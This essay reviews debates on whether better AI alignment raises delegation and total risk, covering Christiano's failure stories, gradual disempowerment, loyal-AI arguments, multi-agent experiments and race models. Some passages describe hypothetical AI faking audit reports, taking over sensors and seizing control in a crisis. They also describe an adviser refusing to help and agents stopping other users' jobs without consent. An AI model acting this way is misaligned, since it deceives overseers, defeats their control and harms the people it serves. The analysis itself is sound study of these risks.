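Even if companies released every AI system regardless of its faults, the faults might still limit how much other firms delegate to it. Suppose rivals' lower costs force a firm that processes invoices to buy an AI agent that gets one payment in 50 wrong, at an average cost of £100 per mistake. The expected loss is £2 per unchecked payment, so if a clerk can catch the mistakes for £1 per invoice, the firm will keep the clerk. If the agent gets only one payment in 5,000 wrong, the expected loss falls to 2p, which is less than the cost of checking, so the firm will stop checking each payment.

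Competition doesn't change this result so long as the firm pays for its own mistakes. A rival that used the worse agent without the clerk would save £1 per invoice but lose £2. If suppliers bear £90 of each £100 mistake, however, the firm's own expected loss is only 20p, so it saves money by not checking, and competitors that keep checking have higher costs. Competition therefore favours unchecked use of faulty AI most strongly where the faults hurt somebody other than the user.

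Unreliable AI may also be deployed where speed decides who wins. In Christiano's 2021 story, people expect automated systems to manage drones in fast battles between machines, because humans wouldn't be able to follow them. A commander who insisted on approving each move might lose to an enemy with worse software and no such rule. In cases like these, better alignment reduces the harm per task without adding much delegation, whereas in the invoice firm's original position it also increases delegation.

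### Losing influence to misaligned AI

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how the world might go wrong if people fail to solve intent alignment. In the first part of his account, people lose influence because AI pursues measurable substitutes for what they want. This resembles gradual disempowerment but has a different cause, since Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence even if each AI system did what its user wanted.

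Christiano first distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. To get Bob to vote for Alice, an AI system can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the society he wants, because no quick result will show whether the help was good. Similarly, a fall in reported crime is easier to measure than a fall in crime. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can search a huge number of strategies for ones that improve the measurement.

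A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Profit is a reasonable proxy for serving customers as long as serving them is the best way to make money. Christiano thinks that under enough optimisation, companies will increasingly make money by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. He also expects police forces to reduce complaints by suppressing them, and advisers to persuade investors who want their wealth to change the world that it has.

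People will notice some of this and respond with better measures and new restrictions. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to repair by their own reasoning, so they automate the repairs, which then also aim at measurable targets. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really do get richer for a while. Any state that slows down falls behind. On AXRP, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who keeps giving instructions but never sees anything happen, and can't work out whom to hold accountable.

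His 2021 story follows the repairs in more detail. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and in a war game the drones let the enemy take a city as long as communications from it still look good. People fix these problems by penalising fraud discovered later, adding more cameras and auditing the auditors. Meanwhile the economy grows so complicated that chief executives mainly decide how to delegate to AI, and depend on AI for their talking points. Some automated auditors always find nothing wrong, while more sceptical ones always report a problem they can't demonstrate in terms humans understand. Finally the machines take over the sensors and make every report perfect, while humans are dead or powerless.

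The slow decline might not last long. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, complained that the 2019 essay's wording hid the outcome, in which AI controls the armies. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would come soon after things went badly wrong, perhaps in about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was the last time people could have done something. The essay's second part describes a more sudden route, in which influence-seeking AI systems behave well until a crisis gives them the chance to take control.

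Several readers doubted the part about proxies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events. Tobias Baumann pointed out that people also chase what they can measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that the weakness wasn't a necessary feature of AI, but said that overcoming it would in some sense require solving alignment. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* notes that Christiano's account depends on the gap between easy and hard goals being much larger for machine learning than for human institutions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected people to solve the problem by default, because AI could improve human reasoning as it became more capable.

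The evidence on this gap is limited. Chen and colleagues' AI agents succeeded at fixing measurable alignment failures, which fits Christiano's expectation, but the experiment didn't test whether the agents were worse at fixing failures that nobody knows how to measure.

If aligned and misaligned AI were equally widespread, Christiano's stories give good reasons to prefer the aligned kind. Workers would lose bargaining power either way, but with misaligned AI people would also lose the ability to find out what was happening and correct it. The stories give less support to the idea that misaligned AI would be equally widespread. Later in the 2021 story, nobody uses carelessly trained systems, because such a system would immediately betray its owner to score well in training. The AI that spreads is AI whose visible faults people have fixed, and each fix makes it easier to keep using it.

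Krueger could therefore use the same story to illustrate his "ditch of danger". The story supports more alignment research only if that research could fix more than the visible faults. Christiano says he imagined a world where alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, and that he didn't choose the story as a case where doing alignment work in advance is especially valuable.

### Keeping AI unreliable to gain time

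If faults do slow the spread of AI, safety researchers could try to gain time by leaving them unfixed. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thinks this would be unwise. He compares it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. That might suit someone who only wants lower taxes, but it is probably a bad way to reduce the harm taxes do to society, because it makes things worse for everyone who still pays them. Likewise, keeping AI unreliable might reduce delegation, but it increases the harm from each task that people delegate anyway.

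The comparison is less convincing for structural harm. Firms may delegate more than is good for society, because the wider loss of human influence is an externality. Unreliable agents discourage delegation, much as a tax on AI would. But a tax raises money a government can spend, whereas the time people spend correcting an agent's mistakes is lost. Unreliability also has the most effect on careful buyers. A hospital may wait for a better system, while a buyer who has decided that speed matters more than alignment goes ahead.

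Christiano also argues that suppressing progress may lead to a sharper jump later. If AI stays awkward to use, people will underestimate it for longer, then invest and adopt faster when they realise their mistake. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. Christiano would also rather the first transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a vast scale, cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers spending only $1 billion at that point could still increase their spending very quickly.

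A jump matters to him because he expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, and a faster advance would shorten that period. He said his 2021 story, set in a world that changes over about three years, would be much scarier if the change were much faster, and much less scary if it were slower. He thinks the overhang would cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF to slow progress. By his estimate some benefit remains, so the case against holding back also depends on the harm that worse-aligned AI does in the meantime.

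Other technologies provide little evidence of large overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities, during which computer hardware keeps improving, and looks for similar cases of rapid growth after a delay. It finds only a partial example, land speed records, which caught up to some extent. That growth didn't last, and few people put much effort into breaking the records.

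A reply published by AI Impacts suggested that most technologies have to wait for research into them, while AI may have to wait for computing power to get cheaper, which would happen even if AI development stopped. *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* argues instead that hardware progress depends on demand from AI companies and so would also slow during a pause. A critic answered that graphics chips had improved because of demand from video games, and that demand for chips to run existing models would keep growing.

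AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two possibilities. After a pause, a developer might catch up to where it would otherwise have been, or it might resume at its old rate. Suppose AI advances one step a year and becomes dangerous at step five. If development pauses for the first two years and then fully catches up, AI still becomes dangerous in year five, with a jump of two steps along the way. If progress resumes at the old rate, AI becomes dangerous in year seven. The real outcome is probably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

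Christiano's argument is stronger for unsolved alignment than for a pause, because developers stop making models more capable during a pause but can continue if only alignment lags behind. The first good alignment solution may then bring several years of accumulated capability into use at once.

How much harm the jump does depends on how people have used the delay. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman note that calls to slow AI rest partly on the idea that a slower rollout gives people more time to identify dangers and write suitable regulations. If legislators do that work, new laws may be ready when adoption jumps. But if they respond only to AI they can see in use, they'll waste the delay and then have less time to react. Christiano thinks a week's delay was worth little in 2018, when people were doing so little to reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a week could be worth a lot when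 governments are close to agreeing on a treaty. But safety researchers who withhold a technique can't choose when the delay ends, because someone else may discover it.

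## The view that loyal AI would protect human influence

Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues accept that better alignment will lead people to delegate more to AI, perhaps nearly everything. But they think people could relate to AI much as shareholders relate to a company, receiving dividends even if they have no idea what it does day to day. They expect loyal AI to pass on the returns, warn its owners when something is going wrong, and help them put it right.

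Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, argues that loyal AI would protect human influence in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), his rough notes on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He can imagine all humans losing power even if researchers solve alignment, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

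### Owners and advisers

Davidson argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. These owners can stay competitive without supervising their AI, because they can let it make as much money as possible and still own the proceeds. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of the computing power the systems run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax anything left over.

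Davidson expects people with money to keep their cultural influence too. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people will decide what sells. He also expects that those who fall for manipulative AI will visibly do badly, and that others will copy the people who are flourishing. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive.

He finds it hardest to see how political leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose power. They could have truthful AI advisers, far more capable than any human, that would warn them if they were heading for disaster. They would still have to cooperate, but there are only a few dozen of them and they deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate.

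Another critic thought that self-interest would protect human influence even if people didn't cooperate. Nobody running an organisation would knowingly hand it to an AI loyal to the organisation's mission instead of to the people in charge. Shareholders and officials would ask their advisers whether a proposed change would reduce their power, and oppose it if so. Some people might be fooled, but the critic expected the rest to keep their power.

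Davidson also doubts that handing over decisions is bad in itself. He thinks people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to let aligned AI govern in their place. He sees little urgency because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and they will have better AI to help them by then.

### What ownership is worth

Kulveit replied that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights. This is already true, but workers who lose their savings today can still earn a living. Without wages, everybody would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension.

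People can also keep formal ownership of something after they lose control of it. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century, when the king had a lot of say over the money. The money is still collected in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend it.

A reader objected that English kings lost their power largely by force rather than through quiet drift. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The reader thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover. The reader also saw a quieter cause. The best writers were mostly commoners, and they persuaded some aristocrats to share power. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire because few royalists were as witty. AI might remove the commoners' advantage,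 since even a side with 1% of the funding could produce plenty of witty material.

Kulveit also thinks Davidson relies too heavily on consumers. Culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it influences demand as well as supply. He notes that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing politics on American social media, and even Elon Musk's opinions, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answered that humans will own the AI that produces culture. But people already own the companies that produce clickbait, and those companies still compete to make it more addictive.

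### Loyal to whom?

An AI system can be aligned with its user and still harm everyone else, and the user may be an institution. Kulveit expects governments and companies to have AI that serves them as institutions. If the US government's AI serves the state, officials may end up approving decisions they have no real part in. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee being sidelined and change the AI's goals. Kulveit answers that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them, so they may be less free to change course than their titles suggest.

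An AI adviser inside such an institution may be honest but not much help. One defender of the paper imagined asking an AI whether society was on course for disempowerment. In this scenario, the AI answers that it is, and that avoiding disempowerment would take a massive reform of government. It then says it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

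People may also ignore good advice. Political leaders already appoint bad advisers, a pattern that Steve Byrnes has called "conservation of wisdom". An obedient AI might not question a user's beliefs if the user doesn't want it to.

Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI but stop selling it because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. The companies then deceive themselves about what they are selling, so even their own staff have no honest adviser. A minority still wants the truth, but everyone else takes that minority's warnings as attacks. Davidson still doubted this scenario, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

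### When everyone gains by delegating

Suppose ten governments are each deciding whether to hand military decisions to AI. A government that does so gains three units of influence, but all ten governments, itself included, lose one unit each. Whatever the others do, each government is two units better off if it hands its decisions over. If all ten do it, each gains three and loses ten, so each ends up seven units worse off. An adviser that is loyal to one government and can't change what the others do should recommend handing the decisions over.

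A good adviser would also suggest a treaty. Davidson thinks AI would make one easier to negotiate. But in his own counter-scenario, a government's AI might have to inspect another country's AI, including its code and training data, before trusting it, and that country may refuse for fear of leaking secrets. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, added that there is often no clearly right way to divide the gains from cooperation. Another co-author wasn't sure whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. AI diplomats might settle an arms race, or they might compete to make threats they can't take back.

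A defender of the paper used an example of two teams to show how competition could remove people from control. Each team has humans and AI, and the more powerful team at the end of the week survives. Team A's humans tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's humans ask for the same, as long as they are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive, but that its humans would not be in charge.

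A critic replied with a hypothetical race between two AI companies, A and B, in which B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If researchers have solved alignment, B's AI can compete as hard as A's and let its owners decide how to use the winnings, so B wins almost half the time. If they haven't, B might spend a month on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. To win, B then has to start more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance, so its chance of winning with loyal AI is 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six.

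The view that loyal AI would protect human influence assumes that a group gives up resources for alignment only once. If two equal groups grow at the same rate and one gives up 10% of its resources once, it keeps about 47% of the total indefinitely. If it instead loses 1% of its resources every month to keep people in charge, its share falls to about 23% after ten years and 0.2% after fifty. Loyal AI therefore protects its owners only if its loyalty doesn't keep slowing it down, or if rules also slow its competitors.

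### The monkeys and their representatives

One of the paper's authors gave another example in the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Some monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city where humans do all the important business. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely speak up for them, while other people and organisations in the city pursue only their own growth.

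The representatives can see what is happening, but they can't always make money as freely as people who don't work for monkeys. The representatives eventually become a small and fairly powerless group. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent.

In this story, the monkeys' representatives stay loyal, but the monkeys still lose because some humans don't serve any monkey, serving one puts a human at a lasting disadvantage, and the monkeys need land that others want. It is uncertain whether people would face the same conditions with AI.

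Mowshowitz expects competition to lead many people to make their AI fully autonomous on purpose. He calls the struggle to keep control after solving alignment "Phase 2". Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to speak for them, which Mowshowitz thinks would help without solving the central problem. Davidson doubts that serving people would put an AI at a competitive disadvantage, since it could act without supervision and still hand over its profits.

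One critic estimated that feeding everyone costs around 1% of world GDP, and that the share would fall as AI made the economy grow. The estimate assumes that food stays fairly cheap. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, food could become more expensive as the economy grows, as rent does for the monkeys. The analogy is imperfect, though, because people write the property laws and build the AI, whereas monkeys had no say in human law or human nature.

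### Changing what people want

An adviser can also reduce people's influence by changing their goals. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI built to satisfy human intentions will tend to do this even if it never seeks power. They use "agency" to mean having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them.

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an intent-aligned system picks the action it expects a person to rate most highly, given what that person wants. Training examples can't cover situations that people have never seen or can't understand, so a high rating doesn't guarantee a good result. Simple wishes are also easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so a system that influences people's wishes can get higher ratings by narrowing them, and people may still feel in control while this happens. Mitelut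 and colleagues report that in their simulations, AI could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences.

They want AI to count agency separately from reward. In their formula, a person's agency is the sum of the values of their available goals:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + …

The value *f* of a goal depends on how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and how achievable it is. The AI should choose the action with the best total of reward and future agency, counting everyone it affects. A penalty factor multiplies the new value of any goal that has become less valuable, so that a gain in one goal doesn't excuse the loss of another.

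Suppose someone has two goals worth 10 each. An action raises one to 17 and reduces the other to 6, so the plain sum rises from 20 to 23. With a penalty factor of 0.25, the reduced goal counts as only 1.5, so the total falls to 18.5 and the action counts as a loss. But if the action raises one goal to 21 and reduces the other to zero, the total is 21 whatever the factor, because zero times any factor is zero, and the action counts as a gain. The penalty discourages partial losses but has no effect on complete ones, which Mitelut and colleagues introduced it to prevent. Subtracting a penalty for each loss would avoid this.

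Their definition of intent alignment is also narrower than Christiano's. An AI that persuades people to accept "the best solutions they can 'get away with'" isn't clearly trying to do what they want. The argument applies more directly to systems trained to win approval than to perfectly loyal ones. Still, a loyal AI has to give some advice, and if a person's wishes depend on how it describes the options, it can't choose a description just by following those wishes.

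### An experiment with one agent per user

The argument over loyal agents usually relies on imagined cases. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a small part of it experimentally. They used up to five leading AI models in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce. Researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs, programmers a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients the urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups a food order or a booking.

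In one version a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In another, each user had their own agent and the agents could send each other messages. Paliskara and colleagues also tested teams without messaging. They normally ran each version of a scenario 20 times and scored how well the group did, for example by the value of the jobs it completed. The coordinator did better than the messaging teams in all four settings. The results for two Claude models in three of them were:

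| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request about the shared order or booking, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did. Without messaging, research teams achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 teams at the clinic did better without messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

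As research teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the shared orders, other agents had nearly always sent the key request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message arrived. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' research jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so respecting other users' jobs may have lowered the group's score.

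Simple changes closed much of the gap. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, above their coordinator. Agents were told not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. In the code queue, a team lead, a shared list of priorities and an early decision about what to drop brought teams of both models to 97%. These results partly support Davidson's hope that AI can learn to coordinate, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may have nobody to appoint a lead.

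The experiment shows that a group can do badly even when every agent has a reasonable request to carry out and enough skill to do it. It is weaker evidence that loyalty causes the damage, because an agent that never starts its user's jobs is failing that user. The experiment also didn't compare the agents with people sharing the same resources, so the results can't show whether delegating to AI made matters worse.

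A society has laws, elections and reputations, and people can change its rules over many years. Paliskara and colleagues measured completed tasks but not who had the power to decide which tasks mattered. A coordinator that runs a clinic's calendar is harmless, but one that decided what everyone in a country received would hold enormous power.

Small details of a simulation can also greatly affect its results. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 of eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every case. Copies of one model may think so alike that they need an artificial reason to act differently, which would make them a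 poor stand-in for a varied population.

### Everyone or a few

Davidson's argument is strongest against the idea that every human will lose power. He accepts that most people could lose their influence once nobody needs their work. The people who own capital and control AI could end up with nearly all the power without planning to, just by leaving markets alone.

Small groups might also deliberately use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson researches this risk with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) covers their work. On a podcast from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson pointed out that military coups have been common when people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception for most of history.

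Loyal AI could help prevent the disempowerment of everyone, because at least its owners would have capable AI working for them, but it could also make it easier for a few people to rule. AI that is perfectly loyal to a ruler would carry out orders that soldiers and officials might refuse. A critic of the paper argued that rule by one billionaire wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, since a human would still control the future. Another reader found that disgusting, and such control would be of little benefit to anyone else.

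The distribution of AI and capital therefore matters as much as whether AI is loyal. Davidson suggests taxing AI and giving everyone a share of the money, which the law would require them to invest. They could spend only the returns, so the state wouldn't need to redistribute income every year. But the state would still have to enforce the law and protect the investments, and people would have to secure that protection while the state still needed their work and taxes.

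## When safer AI can raise total risk

Whether better alignment reduces total harm depends on how much more people then delegate to AI and how much the extra delegation harms everyone else. Models from economics and AI race research can't determine how people will respond, but they show under which assumptions total harm would rise or fall.

### When a principal delegates

Economists have long studied when someone should let a better-informed but biased expert decide for them. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes a standard model from Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. For example, a manager might have to set an advertising budget. The right budget in millions of pounds, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows *t* and the manager doesn't, but the agent always wants to spend *b* more than *t*.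 Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one they prefer, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

A manager who decides alone does best to choose 0.5, and loses 1/12 (about 0.083) on average. An agent who is free to choose always overspends by *b*, so the manager loses *b*². Delegation is therefore better for the manager if *b*² is less than 1/12, or *b* is less than about 0.29. A manager who already had a fair idea of *t* would lose less by deciding alone, so would delegate only to a less biased agent.

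The manager could also keep the decision and ask the agent for advice, but a biased agent will slant its advice, so the manager loses some of what the agent knows. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that the manager prefers to delegate the decision unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the manager's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves the manager worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. A firm can therefore have a selfish reason to give the final say to an agent that is still somewhat biased.

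Holmström's manager can do better still by setting a spending limit, as the invoice firm did when it let its agent pay anything under £500. For a bias *b* of up to 0.5, the best limit is 1 − *b*. An agent with a bias of 0.2 gets a limit of 0.8 and spends exactly what it wants in 60% of cases. If its bias falls to 0.1, the limit rises to 0.9 and it spends exactly what it wants in 80% of cases.

A less biased agent doesn't always get a wider choice of decisions. Anesi and Seidmann studied the same model with only a few possible values of *t*, and found that a small change in bias usually shifts the permitted decisions up or down without changing the size of the set. But a more biased agent is worth less to the principal. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) has a similar result for algorithms, in which the principal never gains from a more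 misaligned agent and may stop delegating to it.

With AI, the principal may not know how large the bias is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a principal who is unsure about both the AI's values and the accuracy of its beliefs. The paper proves that a principal willing to delegate every possible decision needs near-perfect alignment. If the principal learned exactly what the AI believed and wanted, they would have to agree with its preferences between options.

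Delegating particular kinds of decision requires much less alignment. People use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more than they do. An AI system may also have greater "reach", Herrmann and colleagues' term for the ability to do things its principal can't. Reach can make even a misaligned system worth using, but it can also bring the system into situations a human would never have faced, such as high-stakes negotiations between machines.

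Each improvement in alignment makes a few more kinds of task worth delegating, as does each improvement in the AI's knowledge or skill, so there is no single level of alignment at which people start to delegate. But a more capable AI may sometimes be less attractive to deploy. In the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), firms give a more capable system more authority before they have learned to govern it, and the damage from a security breach can then grow faster than the gain in productivity.

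### Risk compensation

Economists use the term risk compensation for people taking more risk because each act has become safer. It can offset some or all of a safety gain, or even outweigh it. As in the invoice example, total direct harm rises only if use grows by a larger factor than harm per use shrinks. Use would have to grow by more than 11% if harm per use fell by 10%, and more than tenfold if it fell by 90%.

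The classic example is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other safety measures found little or no compensation. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a review by Hedlund concluded that compensation depends on whether people notice the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and whether they control the situation. All four factors could easily apply to a firm with an AI agent. The firm sees the agent making fewer mistakes, saves money by delegating more, and decides how much to delegate.

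A model with a single AI lab shows how extreme compensation can get. The lab chooses the capability, *C*, of the system it deploys, and outside researchers supply an amount of safety work, *S*. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), so twice as much safety work lets the lab deploy twice as much capability at the same risk. The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

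(*C* + *k*) × *e*^(−*C*/*S*)

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment if *S* is below *k*. When *k* is zero, the probability of survival is always 37%, because the lab offsets every safety gain with extra capability. When *k* is positive, as it would be for most people, more safety work makes survival less likely once the lab has begun to deploy. The table gives the results for *k* = 1, with unlimited capability and with capability capped at 3.

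| Safety work (*S*) | Capability, no maximum | Survival, no maximum | Capability, maximum of 3 | Survival, maximum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

At first AI is so dangerous that the lab doesn't deploy it. Some safety work makes it worth deploying, which creates a new risk. That risk falls again only when the lab has no more capability to add. Aviation followed a similar pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight far safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response. The evidence that people respond to better safety by taking more risk is much stronger in motor racing,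 where slightly more speed can win the race.

The lab in this model judges the risk correctly and accepts more of it because it gets more from AI. As *S* rises from 1 to 4, the lab's expected benefit rises from 1 to about 1.9. The result is bad for people who share the risk but not the benefit, or who value survival more than the lab does. A lab that misjudges the risk may compensate too much or too little.

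The model's most important assumption is that the lab is holding back. One critic doubted that AI developers were showing much restraint or that they necessarily ever would. In that case they are already at the bottom of the table, where safety work can only help. The model's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this could well change once AI systems offered enormous benefits but carried a serious risk of catastrophe. The critic also pointed out that much technical safety work informs people about risks as well as reducing them. If researchers show a lab that its system is more dangerous than it believed, the lab has reason to deploy less.

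### The threshold argument

In another argument, a developer releases a system once its risk falls below some level. That level is higher than society would choose, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Suppose a company will accept a 5% chance of disaster and the public would accept 0.1%. At 8% risk, the company holds the system back, and the public faces no danger from it. If research halves the risk to 4%, the company releases the system, and the public's risk from it rises from zero to 4%. The public would approve the release only if research first cut the risk another fortyfold, to 0.1%.

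Krueger's "ditch of danger" follows the same pattern, but he attributes it to commercial incentives. In Dai's argument, leaders also wait, but they wait for particular problems to look solved, not for overall risk to reach a certain level.

How much harm safety research does depends on how AI fails. If failures range from minor to catastrophic, any safety research makes them somewhat less severe, and that benefit may outweigh the risk from earlier release. The argument that safety research raises total risk is strongest if a system is either safe or catastrophic and its weaker predecessors show no sign of the danger. For example, a cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies wouldn't sell, so its maker would have to fix the problem. The fixed robot might then sell so well that the company expected its next, far more capable model to be safe too. Without the earlier fixes, there might have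 been no market for robots, and the company might never have built the next model.

The effect also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, a little more research is unlikely to solve it but could lead a company to believe its system is safe enough. If researchers are close to a solution, the same amount of research could make a system safe that would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

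An outsider changes little by doing research that companies would pay for anyway. An outsider has more effect by doing theoretical work that any developer could use, because companies are less likely to pay for it. That work could be the most valuable of all, or the most harmful if it supplied the last step needed to sell a system that was nearly but not quite safe.

The person who made this argument still favoured continuing safety research while its value was uncertain, reasoning that a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A reader replied that the opposite is often true, because people who are paid to do something tend to keep doing it. Neither had an estimate of how many releases were waiting on safety research, and the argument works only if some were.

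### Races between developers

Competition gives a developer another reason to convert safety into performance. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) modeled this, and anyone can explore the model in the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. For each level of safety, a curve shows the best performance a company can achieve. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so a company could be safer at the same performance. But it could also choose higher performance at more risk, and if its rivals do that, it may lose unless it does too. Modeling Cooperation, the group that made the app with Trager, writes that competition can erode the breakthrough's whole benefit.

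Companies eventually reach what the group calls the performance boundary, where more performance is too expensive to be worth having. A company that cares little about safety may be there already. If so, it can't go any further, and a safety breakthrough always reduces risk. A fairly careful company can still become less careful, so a small breakthrough may achieve nothing, and only one large enough to bring the company to the boundary is sure to help. Safety research is therefore most reliably useful when developers care little about safety.

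Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would leave total risk higher than before. In its model, this happens only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. This conclusion is much milder than that of the single-lab model, where safety work raises total risk whenever the lab values life without AI and is far from its limit. The group also says that its model leaves out safety research that moves the performance boundary itself. Alignment research may well do that, because a system that follows instructions better can do more useful work.

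Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a wider range of cases where safety improvements backfire. In their model, two states race to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's utility by *e*, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity and set between 0 and 1.

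In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. Suppose both states are at level 2 and the powerful version carries a 22% risk. Both are then willing to use the weaker version, and the chance that the race ever ends in disaster is about 9%. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 19%, each state does better by switching to it, and the chance of disaster rises to about 20%. To bring that chance back below 9%, researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8%.

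For bitter enemies, by contrast, a safety improvement reduces the danger. If enmity is 0.6, both states use the powerful version even at a risk of 22%, and the chance of disaster is about 23%. Cutting the risk to 19% reduces that chance to about 20%, because both states were already using the powerful version. Less enmity never increases the danger, but it makes a small safety improvement more likely to backfire.

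Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results with rival powers until those results can greatly reduce the danger. They also suggest making weaker versions of the technology safer, so that states choose those over more powerful ones. Their analysis assumes that states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour available. Real rivals may not manage that, in which case they would already be less restrained, and sharing safety results could reduce their restraint by less.

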